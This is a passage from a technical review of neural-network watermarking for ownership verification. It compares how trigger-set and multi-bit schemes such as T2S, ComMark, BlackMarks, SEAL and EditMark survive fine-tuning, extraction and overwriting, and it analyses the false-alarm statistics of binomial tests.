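Ngo and colleagues compared Adi and colleagues' method with four later ones on CIFAR-10. They gave each network 200 trigger images of one type, which was either photographs with added noise, photographs with overlaid text, photographs with adversarial perturbations, or unrelated pictures of house numbers. They then fine-tuned the networks for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 images they had held back.

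All five methods lost trigger labels, and none was consistently better than the others. Trigger accuracy fell even for the method with a mathematical guarantee that the mark would survive any change to the weights up to a certain size.

Giving every trigger the same label, "airplane", usually preserved more of the mark than using several labels, most clearly in a vision transformer. But a single label is weaker evidence of a mark, because an unmarked network that tends to classify unfamiliar images as airplanes would give many triggers the expected label.

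Ngo and colleagues also found that retraining can restore a faded mark. They retrained the fine-tuned networks for 30 epochs on the original training images, without any triggers, and in some cases trigger accuracy returned to 100%. They suggest that mild fine-tuning leaves the weights near their old position, so training on the original data can return them to it. Recovery was clearest with the unrelated house numbers, which should have been the weakest choice according to Li and colleagues' argument. It was less noticeable with overlaid text, where retraining sometimes weakened the mark further. To use this method, the owner would need permission to retrain the suspect model, perhaps through a service that offers fine-tuning or with a neutral examiner's help.

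Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) later reported much better results in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. They marked small conventional networks for four tasks: recognising digits, clothing, spoken letters and physical activities. The mark used 50 artificial triggers with random labels, repeated until they equalled 1% of the training data. Accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. After fine-tuning on new data, the networks still gave the chosen labels for between 49.7 and 50 of the 50 triggers on average.

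The two studies used different networks, data and training settings, so the gap has several possible causes. The strength of fine-tuning is probably one, since Ngo and colleagues found that larger training steps made the mark harder to restore.

Poursiami and colleagues also tried to overwrite the marks by training the networks on 50 competing triggers. The conventional networks kept at least 49.3 of the owner's labels and learned between 18.7 and 31.7 of the competing ones. With ten classes, the test required 14 matches to keep the false-alarm probability below 0.1%, so both marks passed. Overwriting therefore left the owner's mark detectable but made the network appear to have two owners.

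The study mainly concerned a less common kind of classifier, which represents each class by one long vector. In the simplest version, which adds up the vectors of all the training examples in a class, the mark failed from the start. The triggers had too little influence among thousands of ordinary examples, and the model gave the assigned label for only three to eight of the 50, about as many as by chance. Two versions that correct their vectors after each mistake learned nearly all the labels. Memorising a trigger set evidently depends on training that repeatedly revisits the examples a model gets wrong.

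### Copies trained on the model's answers

Model extraction, or copying a model by querying it, is a much harder test than fine-tuning because the copy, called a surrogate, starts with new weights. In Poursiami and colleagues' experiments, every surrogate lost the mark. On the digit task, the surrogate agreed with the original on 98.5% of ordinary inputs but on only five of the 50 triggers, the number expected by chance. The copier had queried the original only with ordinary inputs, so the answers contained almost no information about the original's responses to the triggers.

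Several schemes try to tie the triggers to the ordinary task, so that a surrogate cannot learn the task without the triggers. Entangled watermarking trains the network to form similar internal representations of triggers and ordinary images. Ngo and colleagues tested it against a copier who had the original training images but received only the network's top label for each. The surrogate inherited between 65% and 69% of the trigger labels for three types of trigger, but only 8.5% for overlaid text. With Adi and colleagues' method, the figures ranged from 0% for noise to 19.5% for adversarial perturbations. The best result in the study was 96.5%, for a vision transformer trained to preserve the mark under small changes to its weights.

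The lower figures are hard to interpret because all the triggers in this test had the same label. A surrogate that had not inherited the watermark might still label 18% of house numbers as airplanes. Retraining on the original data had restored marks after fine-tuning, but it did not restore them in surrogates.

DAWN takes a different approach and leaves the model itself unmarked. According to Li and colleagues, an extra component in the online service picks a small fraction of each client's queries and answers them incorrectly. A surrogate trained on the answers learns these mistakes, so the copier's incorrectly answered queries become the trigger set. The drawback is that honest customers also receive some wrong answers. DAWN also does not help if someone leaks the weights.

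### Rehearsing the extraction

The most direct way to make a watermark survive model extraction is to simulate extraction with a surrogate model during embedding. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a repeated cycle.

1. The owner trains a marked network in the usual way, along with an unmarked network that will play the surrogate.
2. The surrogate takes a training step towards the marked network's answers on ordinary images.
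3. The owner measures the surrogate's loss on the triggers, L_WM, and works out how the marked network's weights influenced it.
4. The owner adjusts the marked network to lower this loss while keeping it accurate on the ordinary task, then returns to step 2.

Step 3 uses the chain rule. If θ_T stands for the marked network's weights and θ_S for the surrogate's, then

∂L_WM/∂θ_T = (∂L_WM/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_T).

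The last factor describes how changing the marked network would have changed the surrogate's training step. Because the surrogate is never trained on the triggers, it has to learn the trigger response from the marked network's outputs on ordinary images. The rehearsal takes only a few epochs. On CIFAR-10, the marked network was 89.5% accurate, compared with 90.1% for an unmarked one.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, changed the triggers instead. They removed fine detail from ordinary images, much as JPEG compression does, and trained the network to give all the resulting images one chosen label. The change is invisible and spreads over the whole image. The owner can make new triggers at any time, because the network responds to the compression rather than to a fixed list of pictures.

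The table compares the two studies' results for Knockoff, an extraction method that trains a surrogate on the original model's outputs for a large set of images. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and let the copier see only the top label.

| Scheme | Tested by | Trigger labels inherited | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid text | Mei and colleagues | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| Entangled watermarking | Mei and colleagues | 0.6% | 83.5% |
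| SSW, which adapts the triggers during rehearsal | Mei and colleagues | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| T2S | Mei and colleagues | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| Overlaid text | Yang and colleagues | 15.1% | 39.7% |
| Abstract images | Yang and colleagues | 40.0% | 30.6% |
| Two images joined together | Yang and colleagues | 89.8% | 16.7% |
| ComMark | Yang and colleagues | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. The originals in both studies were close to 90% accurate, so Yang and colleagues' surrogates were poor copies that few people would want to use. A broken surrogate can also pass a single-label trigger test without inheriting the watermark, if it gives nearly every image the chosen label. This may have happened in a traffic-sign test, where ComMark's surrogate gave the chosen label for 100% of the triggers but classified only 3.7% of ordinary signs correctly. ComMark's most convincing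 extraction result comes from CIFAR-10, with a copier who saw every class probability. That surrogate was 72.3% accurate and inherited 98.9% of the trigger labels.

ComMark's watermark largely survived changes to the network. On CIFAR-10 it kept 98.1% of its trigger labels after fine-tuning, and more than 95% after pruning removed 90% of the weights, at which point every competing scheme had fallen below 50%. But ordinary image processing can set off the mark by mistake. The marked network gave the chosen label to 19% of normal CIFAR-10 images compressed in the WebP format, about twice the rate expected by chance. JPEG photographs could set it off more often, since the trigger imitates JPEG compression.

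Models derived from a network with an entangled watermark inherited almost none of the mark in Mei and colleagues' test, but up to 69% of it in Ngo and colleagues'. The strength of the entanglement may explain the difference. Ngo and colleagues' marked network was about six percentage points less accurate than an unmarked one, while Mei and colleagues' was only about one point less accurate. An owner may have to give up accuracy to make this method work.

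T2S gives the strongest evidence so far that a trigger mark can survive extraction, because its surrogates remained useful and unmarked networks gave the chosen label for fewer than 1% of the triggers. The mark also survived when the surrogate had a different design, although the share of inherited labels fell to 80.5% for a vision transformer, even with full probabilities available. With only top labels available, the share was 90.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but 68.7% on CIFAR-100.

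The mark weakened further when surrogates were trained on the correct labels for the training images as well as the original model's answers. On CIFAR-10, these surrogates inherited 73.9% of the trigger labels, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points between runs. The surrogate learns the task directly from the correct labels, so it relies less on the answers that carry the mark.

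## Reading a message through a model's answers

A trigger set already contains a string of labels, so an owner could choose labels that encode a message. The owner would train each customer's copy on the same secret inputs but with a different set of labels, then read the labels back from a suspect service to find out whose copy it runs.

If the decoder can distinguish B different answers, each answer carries up to log₂ B bits of the message, so K trigger inputs carry up to K·log₂ B bits. A classifier with ten classes returns at most about 3.3 bits per query, and one with 1,000 classes returns at most about 10.

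A white-box decoder has much more information than a black-box one. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the decoder reads the exact values of 576 numbers, and every bit of the message depends on all of them. A black-box decoder has to infer each bit from the service's answers. If the service returns only the top label, the decoder can't measure how close the network came to giving a different one. Each bit also tends to depend on the answer to a single input, so changing that answer is enough to lose the bit.

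### BlackMarks: one picture per bit

Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, who also developed DeepSigns, presented *BlackMarks* (2019) as the first complete multi-bit scheme for black-box verification. It sorts a classifier's classes into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1, so each query returns one bit, however many classes there are.

1. The owner runs training images through the finished network and averages the output layer's scores for each class. A clustering algorithm then puts classes with similar averages in the same group.
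2. For each bit of the message, the owner takes an image from a class in the matching group. The owner adds a slight disturbance, calculated to make the network answer with a class from the other group.
3. The owner fine-tunes the network until it gives the disturbed images their true labels again.
4. The owner discards any image that unmarked networks also label correctly, because it says nothing about the mark. This means starting with more images than the message has bits.
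5. To read the message, the owner submits the remaining images and notes the group of each predicted class.

Suppose vehicles stand for 1 and animals for 0. To embed a 1, the owner could perturb a photograph of a truck so that the original network classifies it as a deer, then train the network to classify it as a truck. The decoder reads a 1 if a suspect network outputs "truck" or any other vehicle, such as "ship". Using only two groups reduces capacity, but it probably makes the bits more robust, because a network is more likely to misclassify a truck as a car than as a deer.

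The researchers tested messages of 20, 30 and 50 bits. According to a later comparison by Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens, marking typically lowered accuracy by around 0.1% and took between 2% and 8% as long as training the network from scratch. *BlackMarks* reports no bit errors after fine-tuning or overwriting. The message also survived pruning of up to 95% of the weights on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

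### What unmarked networks answered

The researchers also tried to read the message from unmarked networks. One ImageNet network got only one of the 50 bits wrong, and two MNIST networks got about one in 30 wrong.

If each bit from an unmarked network agreed with probability one half, at least 49 of 50 bits would agree about once in 22 trillion trials. This happened in a test of a handful of networks, so the assumption is clearly wrong for these images.

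*BlackMarks* avoids false alarms by accepting only a perfect match, so none of the near misses counted as a detection. But a stolen copy that loses one bit also fails the test, and its result looks the same as the unmarked ImageNet network's.

The choice of labels may explain the near misses, although this is an inference from the design that the researchers did not test. Every image carries its true label, so an unmarked network that the disturbance does not fool will recognise the truck as a truck and return the correct bit. Frontier stitching has a similar weakness, since its expected answers are also the correct ones.

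Step 4 should have caught these images, but the researchers checked them only against the original network and three fine-tuned versions of it. The disturbances were designed to fool the original network, and many of them would probably fool the fine-tuned versions too. Independently trained networks would have made a better filter, though training them takes more computation.

Two of the unmarked CIFAR-10 networks produced results that do not fit this explanation, so it can't be complete. To the extent that it is right, it also weakens the robustness results, because fine-tuning on ordinary images teaches a network to give correct labels and is therefore unlikely to erase a message made of correct labels.

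### The same triggers for every copy

In BlackMarks, the choice of images determines the message, so each new message needs a new set of images. An owner with 1,000 customers would have to store 1,000 sets and try them all on a leaked copy. *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications* (Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens, 2024) presents a scheme for companies that install a model on every user's phone or other device. It uses the same 30 trigger images for every copy.

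The classes again form two groups. On CIFAR-10, the clustering put the vehicles in one and the animals in the other. To make a trigger, the owner averages two training images pixel by pixel, one from each group, then adjusts the blended image to lower

ReLU(k − Z_i) + ReLU(k − Z_j) + Σ Z_t, summed over all other classes t.

Here Z_i and Z_j are the network's scores for the two original classes, and ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms raise both scores to at least k, and the sum pushes the remaining scores down. The resulting image has about equally high scores for both classes, such as cat and truck.

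A brief round of fine-tuning then moves each trigger to one side or the other of the boundary between two classes, depending on the bit. The network needs only small changes because the triggers start near that boundary. The owner can make up to 2^30 different copies this way, more than a billion.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before marking | 98.4% | 93.2% | 79.5% |
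| Accuracy after marking | 98.6% | 91.8% | 77.5% |
| Time to mark one copy | 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Bits lost after fine-tuning | up to 2 | up to 2 | up to 3 |
| Bits lost after retraining with a new last layer | up to 3 | up to 1 | up to 10 |

Marking 1,000 copies of the ImageNet network would take about 13 hours. The loss of accuracy, up to two percentage points, is harder to accept and far larger than the loss for BlackMarks.

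The triggers' position near the boundary also makes the bits easier to flip. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly, changed about six of the 30 bits on MNIST and ImageNet. Someone running a stolen copy can also add random noise to every input without modifying the network. With enough noise, half the bits from the ImageNet network were wrong, which is no better than guessing, but the network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

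If a company had assigned each of the billion or so possible messages to a user, any wrong bit would point to another user. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy but leave it to future work. A company with 1,000 customers needs only ten bits to identify them, so it could write each bit three times and take a majority vote. If three of the 30 bits flipped at random, the vote would still recover the customer number about 80% of the time. With ten random errors, the same number as in the worst ImageNet result, the vote would almost never recover it.

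The researchers did not test unmarked networks. An unrelated network might answer these ambiguous triggers almost at random, which would be an improvement on BlackMarks, but it could also tend toward some of the same answers as the original. Either way, the company would need a separate test for whether a mark is present.

*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) gives each recipient's copy of the model a ten-bit signature. It uses a separate trigger for each bit and reads the bit by checking whether the copy responds to that trigger.

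### SEAL: bits in token scores

Language models give a decoder more information. At each step, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A higher score makes that token more likely. In 2026, Abduljabbar and Younis recommended future research on embedding ownership bits in a model's output probabilities. *SEAL*, a scheme by Dai, Li and colleagues, had done something close to this in 2025.

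SEAL attaches each bit to its own anchor fact, which the model can already answer correctly, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The owner picks these facts and makes sure the model assigns a high probability to each answer. For each fact, the owner also draws two secret random directions, v₀ and v₁, at right angles to each other in the model's activation space.

To embed a 1, the owner looks for a small shift in the activations for "Paris" that lines them up with v₁ while the model still answers "France". To embed a 0, the owner uses v₀ instead. The owner then applies model editing, a technique for changing individual facts in a language model without retraining it, though here the answer stays the same. A direct calculation gives a weight change that produces all the required shifts at once and disturbs other knowledge as little as possible.

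With white-box access, the decoder runs the model on "Paris" and checks which direction the activations are closer to. With black-box access, it has to look for that direction's effects on the logits.

1. Before releasing the model, the owner nudges its activations slightly along v₀ and v₁ on a separate set of reference facts and records how the logits change.
2. The owner selects the tokens that respond most strongly, called sentinel tokens. The pattern of changes in their logits is the signature of that direction.
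3. To read a bit from a suspect model, the decoder submits the anchor fact's subject and multiplies the sentinel tokens' logits by each of the two signatures, entry by entry. The bit is 1 if the total for v₁ is larger, and 0 otherwise.

Fine-tuning changes the logits, so the signatures gradually stop matching them. The owner corrects for this by running the reference facts through both the original marked model and the suspect model, then adjusting the signatures for the average difference. In a test on five fine-tuned models, between 4.7% and 15.6% of the bits were wrong without this correction. With it, two models had no errors and the other three each had one wrong bit out of 64.

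This method requires a service that returns logits for the chosen tokens. Dai and colleagues consider that realistic because many commercial services provide such scores. The decoder would fail with a service that returns only text, because the mark is deliberately too weak to change the model's highest-scoring answer.

### Checking SEAL's error rates

The introduction to *SEAL* reports that the average bit error rate under attack was 0.95% with white-box access and 1.21% with black-box access. The tests covered fine-tuning all the weights in selected layers, fine-tuning small added components, distillation, eight-bit quantization and merging with another model.

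The first figure does not match the detailed results, in which 0.95% is the highest white-box error rate, for a 128-bit message after merging. The average over all attacks and message lengths is about 0.2%. The second figure is the black-box average after full fine-tuning alone. It is probably close to the average for all attacks too, because the researchers report an average of 0.69% for white-box and black-box results together.

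The highest black-box bit error rate was 4.10%, or about ten wrong bits in a 256-bit message. It came from merging, which averaged the marked model's weights with those of its fine-tuned version in a 70:30 ratio.

SEAL's longest message had 1,024 bits. The researchers tested this length only against fine-tuning, and the black-box decoder misread three bits. The paper's text reports one error each for messages of 64, 256 and 512 bits, but it also gives an error rate of 0.78% for 512 bits, which would be four errors.

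By default, the fine-tuning changed only layers 5 to 10, while the black-box mark depends mainly on later layers. Before any attack, a mark placed only in layer 5 was unreadable, with 36% of its bits wrong, while a mark placed only in layer 30 had no wrong bits. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the attacker knew which layers held the mark and fine-tuned those. At most two of the 64 bits changed, so the mark's survival in the first test was not solely due to fine-tuning the wrong layers.

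In the distillation test, the marked model was the student. It started with all its marked weights and learned from a different teacher, so the test doesn't show whether the mark survives copying by query. A surrogate trained from scratch on a marked model's answers would start without those weights, and could learn to answer that Paris is in France without representing "Paris" in the secret direction.

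SEAL distinguished marked models from unmarked ones better than BlackMarks did. For each of six language models, the researchers compared six modified copies with six unrelated models. The recovered bits of every modified copy were closer to the original message than those of any unrelated model, even with black-box access.

Dai and colleagues, however, require all the bits to match for a claim of ownership. Under that rule, three of the five fine-tuned models in the correction test would have failed because of a single wrong bit. Accepting one error in 64 would raise the false-alarm probability only from 1 in 2^64 to 65 in 2^64, assuming that bits from unmarked models are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. They also propose an error-correcting code that would turn 64 payload bits into a 128-bit message, but they did not test it.

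Longer messages had a larger effect on the models' ordinary performance. Across 15 language benchmarks, scores differed from those of the unmarked models by an average of 2.2 percentage points with a 64-bit message and 5.8 points with a 512-bit message. The researchers call these differences negligible, which is hard to accept for the longer message. An owner who only needs to give each customer a number can use 64 bits.

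### EditMark: bits in the order of an answer

*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to read many bits from plain text. The scheme uses questions with many correct answers, and the model's choice of answer carries the message.

A typical question asks for several random whole-number solutions to an inequality. For example, it might ask for two whole-number solutions to (x − 0)(x − 5) < 0, which has four: 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 12 correct answers if order counts. Listed in dictionary order and numbered from 0, they begin "1, 2", "1, 3", "1, 4", "2, 1", "2, 3", "2, 4". To embed the three bits 101, which is 5 in binary, the owner edits the model so that it gives answer 5, "2, 4". The decoder finds that answer in the list and converts its number back into bits.

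In general, a question with n solutions that asks for m of them has n!/(n − m)! ordered answers and carries

⌊log₂(n! / (n − m)!)⌋ bits.

The researchers used n = 89 and m = 5. That gives 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85, or about 4.98 billion, possible answers to each question. This is just enough to encode 32 bits per question, so four questions carry 128 bits.

| Scheme | What the decoder uses | Bits per trigger | Longest message tested |
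|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMarks | Predicted class | 1 | 50 bits |
| Leroux and colleagues | Predicted class | 1 | 30 bits |
| SEAL | Logits of selected tokens | 1 | 1,024 bits |
| EditMark | Text of the answer | 32 | 128 bits |

Like SEAL, EditMark uses model editing. A single edit often failed to produce the exact answer, so the owner repeats the edit until the model's internal values are close enough to the target. The owner also adds random noise during the calculation to simulate later damage to the weights. Embedding 32 bits took less than 20 seconds, compared with almost two hours for fine-tuning. Even with 128 bits, average scores on four benchmarks changed by at most half a percentage point.

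Similar questions interfere with one another, which limits how many an owner can add. When the researchers wrote all four questions from one template, four of the five models gave the right answer only 27.5% to 50% of the time. With four different templates, all five models answered every question correctly.

The questions are meant to look like ordinary mathematics, but one of the published templates is faulty. The task is to find whole numbers that satisfy log(y − a) + log(y − a′) < 0, and the expected answers lie between a and a′, where the second logarithm is undefined. An operator who noticed such a question might become suspicious.

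An unmarked model will usually answer these questions too, and the decoder will turn its answers into bits. A message of all zeros is a poor choice because it corresponds to listing the smallest solutions in order, which many unmarked models might do anyway.

The success rates for *EditMark* count the share of questions from which the decoder recovers all 32 bits, so they are not comparable with SEAL's bit error rates. One wrong number in an answer counts as one failure, whether it changes a few bits or most of them. A 128-bit message needs four questions. If each question succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the decoder recovers the complete message only 66% of the time.

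The researchers fine-tuned the marked models on 2,000 web texts, using a common method that trains small added components. After three passes through the texts, four of the five models still had success rates above 90%, while Qwen-7B's had fallen noticeably. Every answer survived eight-bit quantization. Four-bit quantization destroyed some of them but also made the models much worse. Pruning and random noise also removed answers and reduced ordinary performance, though sometimes only modestly. In the pruning test, for example, LLaMA-3-8B's score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell by 5%.

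Text answers also depend on the "temperature" that many services set, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1.0, four models still gave the marked answers every time, but GPT-J-6B's success rate fell to 65.9%.

Overwriting did the most damage. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the editing technique and the marked layer, and used them to embed new answers to similar questions. When the attacker also knew most of the wording in the owner's questions, success rates fell to between 3% and 40%. Without the wording, they ranged from 4% to 74%. If the questions failed independently, even a 74% success rate per question would let the decoder recover all 128 bits only about 30% of the time.

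## How a match becomes evidence

Even an unmarked model gives every trigger a label, and a decoder turns any model's answers into bits, so some labels or bits can match the watermark by chance. An owner who finds a partial match in a suspect model therefore has to calculate how often an unmarked model would match at least as well. The same formula gives this false-alarm probability for zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks.

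### The binomial test

Suppose the owner checks n items, each of which is one trigger label or one message bit. If an unmarked model matches each item with probability q, independently of the others, the number of matches M satisfies

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(n, i) q^i (1 − q)^(n − i), summed over i from m to n.

For message bits, q is 1/2, which gives the test described earlier. For trigger labels drawn evenly from B classes, q is 1/B. The owner chooses a tolerable false-alarm probability and sets the threshold at the smallest m that keeps the probability below that limit. The table shows the thresholds for 50 items. Poursiami and colleagues calculated those for 6, 10 and 26 classes, and the row for message bits follows from the same formula.

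| Possible answers per item | Matches expected by chance | Matches needed for under 1% | Matches needed for under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (message bits) | 25 | 34 | 37 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 26 | 1.9 | 7 | 8 |

The number of classes makes a large difference once a model has lost part of its watermark. Suppose fine-tuning makes a ten-class network forget 30 of its 50 triggers. If only the other 20 labels match, the false-alarm probability is about 2.4 × 10^−8, or one in 42 million. On average, three of the forgotten labels would also match by chance, and 23 matches lower the probability to about 7 × 10^−11.

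Suppose a network with 50 binary message bits loses 30 of them. A lost bit still matches by chance half the time, so about 35 of the 50 bits match. An unmarked model would match at least that many about once in 300 tests. With the same share of bits lost, the binary scheme would need about 190 bits to give evidence as strong as the 20 trigger labels.

With more classes, a watermark can lose most of its trigger labels and still be strong evidence. *DAWN* (2019) gives the example of a model with 256 classes and 70 triggers. The owner can accept a suspect model that gets 80% of the trigger labels wrong, and the probability that an unrelated model would pass is still below 2^−64.

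This advantage comes from the number of possible answers (ten or 256), not from the absence of a payload. If the same trigger labels encoded a customer number, a test for that one customer would give the same probabilities.

### Searching a register of customers

A company that finds a leaked model often doesn't suspect a particular customer, so it reads the message and looks for the closest entry in its register. This gives an unmarked model many chances to match someone. If the false-alarm probability for each customer is p, the probability of a false match with at least one of N customers is at most N × p, even if the customers' messages resemble one another.

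For a 50-bit message, an unmarked model matches at least 40 bits of a given customer's message with probability 1.2 × 10^−5. With 10,000 customers, the probability that it matches at least one customer's message this closely is at most 0.12, so up to about one unmarked model in eight would be wrongly attributed to a customer. Requiring at least 45 matching bits lowers this bound to about 2 × 10^−5.

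The stricter threshold also makes a damaged mark more likely to be missed. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023), which tests images from a suspect generator, therefore sets the threshold from the allowed false alarms and then calculates how accurately the decoder must read each bit to avoid misses. The last column below applies this reasoning to a decoder that reads each of the 50 bits correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

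| Matches required | False alarm, one named customer | Bound for 10,000 customers | Marked models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4.7 × 10^−4 | none (above 1) | 0.03% |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| 44 | 1.6 × 10^−8 | 1.6 × 10^−4 | 23% |
| 45 | 2.1 × 10^−9 | 2.1 × 10^−5 | 38% |

To keep false alarms below 0.1%, the company needs 37 matches when it suspects one customer and 44 when it searches the whole register. With the same mark and model, it would miss practically none of the marked copies when it suspects one customer, but almost a quarter when it searches the register. Independent evidence that narrows the list of suspects, such as a record of who downloaded the model, is therefore very useful.

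*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) derives how much text is needed to trace generated text to one of N users. To keep the total risk of a false accusation at δ, the risk to each innocent user must be limited to δ/N, so the length of text needed grows only in proportion to log N. Each tenfold increase in users requires the equivalent of about 3.3 more bits of evidence.

A high average attribution rate can also hide low rates for some users. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) varied the number of registered users from 10 to 1,000,000. False detections stayed close to zero and the average rate of correct attribution stayed close to 100%, but the rate for the worst-served 1% of users fell as the number of users grew.

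A short message may leave no usable threshold. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that even a perfect match of 16 bits occurs by chance with probability 1.5 × 10^−5, so no 16-bit test can keep false alarms below one in a million. With the ten-bit signatures of *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, an unmarked model would match one named recipient's signature perfectly once in 1,024 tests, and if the owner had issued all 1,024 signatures, it would always match someone's. The message needs more bits than it takes to number the customers, because the extra bits distinguish a customer's copy from an unmarked model.

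The same multiplier applies when an owner gives each customer a separate zero-bit trigger set. With 10,000 sets and a threshold of 20 matches out of 50 on a ten-class model, the probability that any set passes by chance is at most 2.4 × 10^−4, which is still low. But testing all the sets takes 500,000 queries, while a multi-bit decoder needs only 50 and then compares the result with the register offline.

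### When an unmarked model is not a fair coin

A modest error in q can change these probabilities by orders of magnitude. If unmarked networks gave the chosen label to 30% of the triggers instead of 10%, 20 or more matches out of 50 would happen in 8.5% of tests instead of one in 42 million. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) therefore replaces 1/B in the formula with the unmarked model's own accuracy on the triggers, and warns that a high value makes the proof of ownership inconclusive. In an extreme case from BlackMarks, an unmarked network returned 49 of 50 bits correctly.

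More queries do not help if q, the assumed probability of a chance match, is wrong. *DeepTracer* (2025), a method for tracing stolen classifiers, assumes that an input without its watermark pattern receives the target label with a probability of about 1/B, where B is the number of classes. In its example, a ten-class model counts as a match if at least 20% of 2,000 queries return the target label. At the assumed rate of 10%, a false alarm is practically impossible. But if an unrelated model gave that label to a quarter of the inputs, perhaps because they looked more like that class than any other, it would be wrongly counted as a match almost every time.

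Message decoders can be biased too. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) examined WavMark, a scheme that hides 32 bits in each second of speech. On unmarked recordings, its decoder was heavily biased towards 0, so the false-alarm rate for an all-zero message did not match the theoretical rate. The paper concludes that, in practice, hiding bits does not guarantee the false-alarm rate.

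A biased decoder can make false matches common. If it outputs 0 for 90% of the bits it reads from unmarked models, its output will match an all-zero 50-bit message in at least 45 positions 62% of the time. With fair bits, the probability is 2 × 10^−9.

### Randomly drawn keys and messages

The owner can make the binomial test valid, without knowing anything about unmarked models, by drawing the trigger labels at random. Suppose the owner takes any 50 trigger inputs and draws each label independently and uniformly from ten classes, without regard to what any model answers. A suspect model that does not derive from the marked one gives a fixed list of 50 answers, and each label matches the corresponding answer with probability exactly 1/10, however unevenly the answers are spread across the classes. A network that classifies every trigger as an airplane would match about five labels, the same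 number as a network that guesses at random.

Poursiami and colleagues used this argument and then checked it. For each of their four tasks, they ran 36,000 tests on unmarked models and models marked with someone else's key. At the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the predicted rates were between 0.029% and 0.077%, and the measured rates were between 0.014% and 0.067%.

The argument also applies to message bits. A decoder that outputs 0 for 90% of bits still matches a randomly drawn message in about half the positions, since about half the message is 1s. The argument fails for an all-zero message that was not drawn at random, because the same decoder would match it in about 90% of positions.

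In white-box schemes, a random key can take the place of a random message. Uchida and colleagues draw the key's entries from a distribution centred on zero, so for any fixed weights each projection is equally likely to be positive or negative, and separate rows of the key give independent signs. When the key is drawn at random, each bit read from an unmarked network is therefore independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though they embedded only ones. The same holds for ST-DM, whose alternating cells are symmetric around zero.

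These guarantees are about the random choice of key, and a particular key can be unlucky. Suppose that 20 of the 50 random labels are "airplane". Any unmarked network that calls unfamiliar images airplanes will then pass every time it is tested with that key. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) states its guarantee over the choice of key too. For any fixed string given to the detector, the probability that a randomly generated key produces a false alarm is at most F, a limit the owner chooses. An owner can guard against an unlucky key by trying it on a few unmarked models before using it.

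The guarantee also requires that the claimant chose the key before seeing the suspect model's answers. Someone who queries the model first can pick labels that match every answer, which is a form of forgery.

### Testing unmarked models

Schemes that cannot use random labels need measurements of how unmarked models respond. These include schemes that give every trigger the same label and schemes that expect the correct label for each image. *SoK* (2021), a comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, notes that an unmarked model's match rate varies with its architecture and with randomness in its training. It estimates thresholds by testing many random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models.

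Such controls can expose a bad assumption, but they cannot establish a very small probability. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that if none of 85 independent unmarked images sets off a detector, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 images without a false alarm. By the same calculation, if 30 unmarked models produce no false alarms, the rate could still be almost 12%. Training 3,688 independent models is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models, so a claim of a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate has to rest on a random draw.

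A threshold taken from measurements also needs checking against the binomial formula. Choi and colleagues measured how many labels a guessed watermark matches on an unmodified CIFAR-10 classifier, and concluded from the distribution that requiring 14 matches out of 100 would keep the probability of a lucky guess below 10^−7. This is hard to reconcile with random labels. With ten classes, a guess should match ten labels on average and reach 14 about 12% of the time, so the test would accept many watermarks that nobody had embedded. The binomial threshold for 10^−7 is 29 matches.

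### Pixel Seal's bound for a fixed message

An owner who wants only a yes-or-no answer can embed the same message every time and test for it. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which hides 256 bits in images, presents this as a way to get a statistical guarantee without calibration. It calculates the false-alarm probability as the share of all possible messages that are at least as close to the known message as the extracted one is. This is the binomial test with q = 1/2, counting mismatched bits instead of matching ones.

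The bound assumes that the decoder is equally likely to output every possible message when it reads an unmarked image. Souček and colleagues state this assumption and argue that, with the bound, the owner does not need the rigorous calibration on unmarked data that other detectors require.

The assumption is strong, and WavMark shows that a trained decoder can violate it. Whether the violation matters depends on how the owner chose the fixed message. If the owner drew the message at random, the earlier argument gives the same bound over that draw, however biased the decoder is. If the owner chose all zeros, or a company name in binary, the bound depends entirely on the decoder's behaviour.

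Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Pixel Seal independently. A limit of one false alarm in a million requires 167 matching bits out of 256. They decoded 85 unmarked images in four versions each and compared the results with 50 unrelated messages. The number of matching bits closely followed the binomial distribution, and the highest count was 158. However, the messages were pseudorandom, so the counts should follow that distribution on average even if the decoder is biased. The test therefore supports the use of random messages but provides little evidence about a fixed, non-random message.

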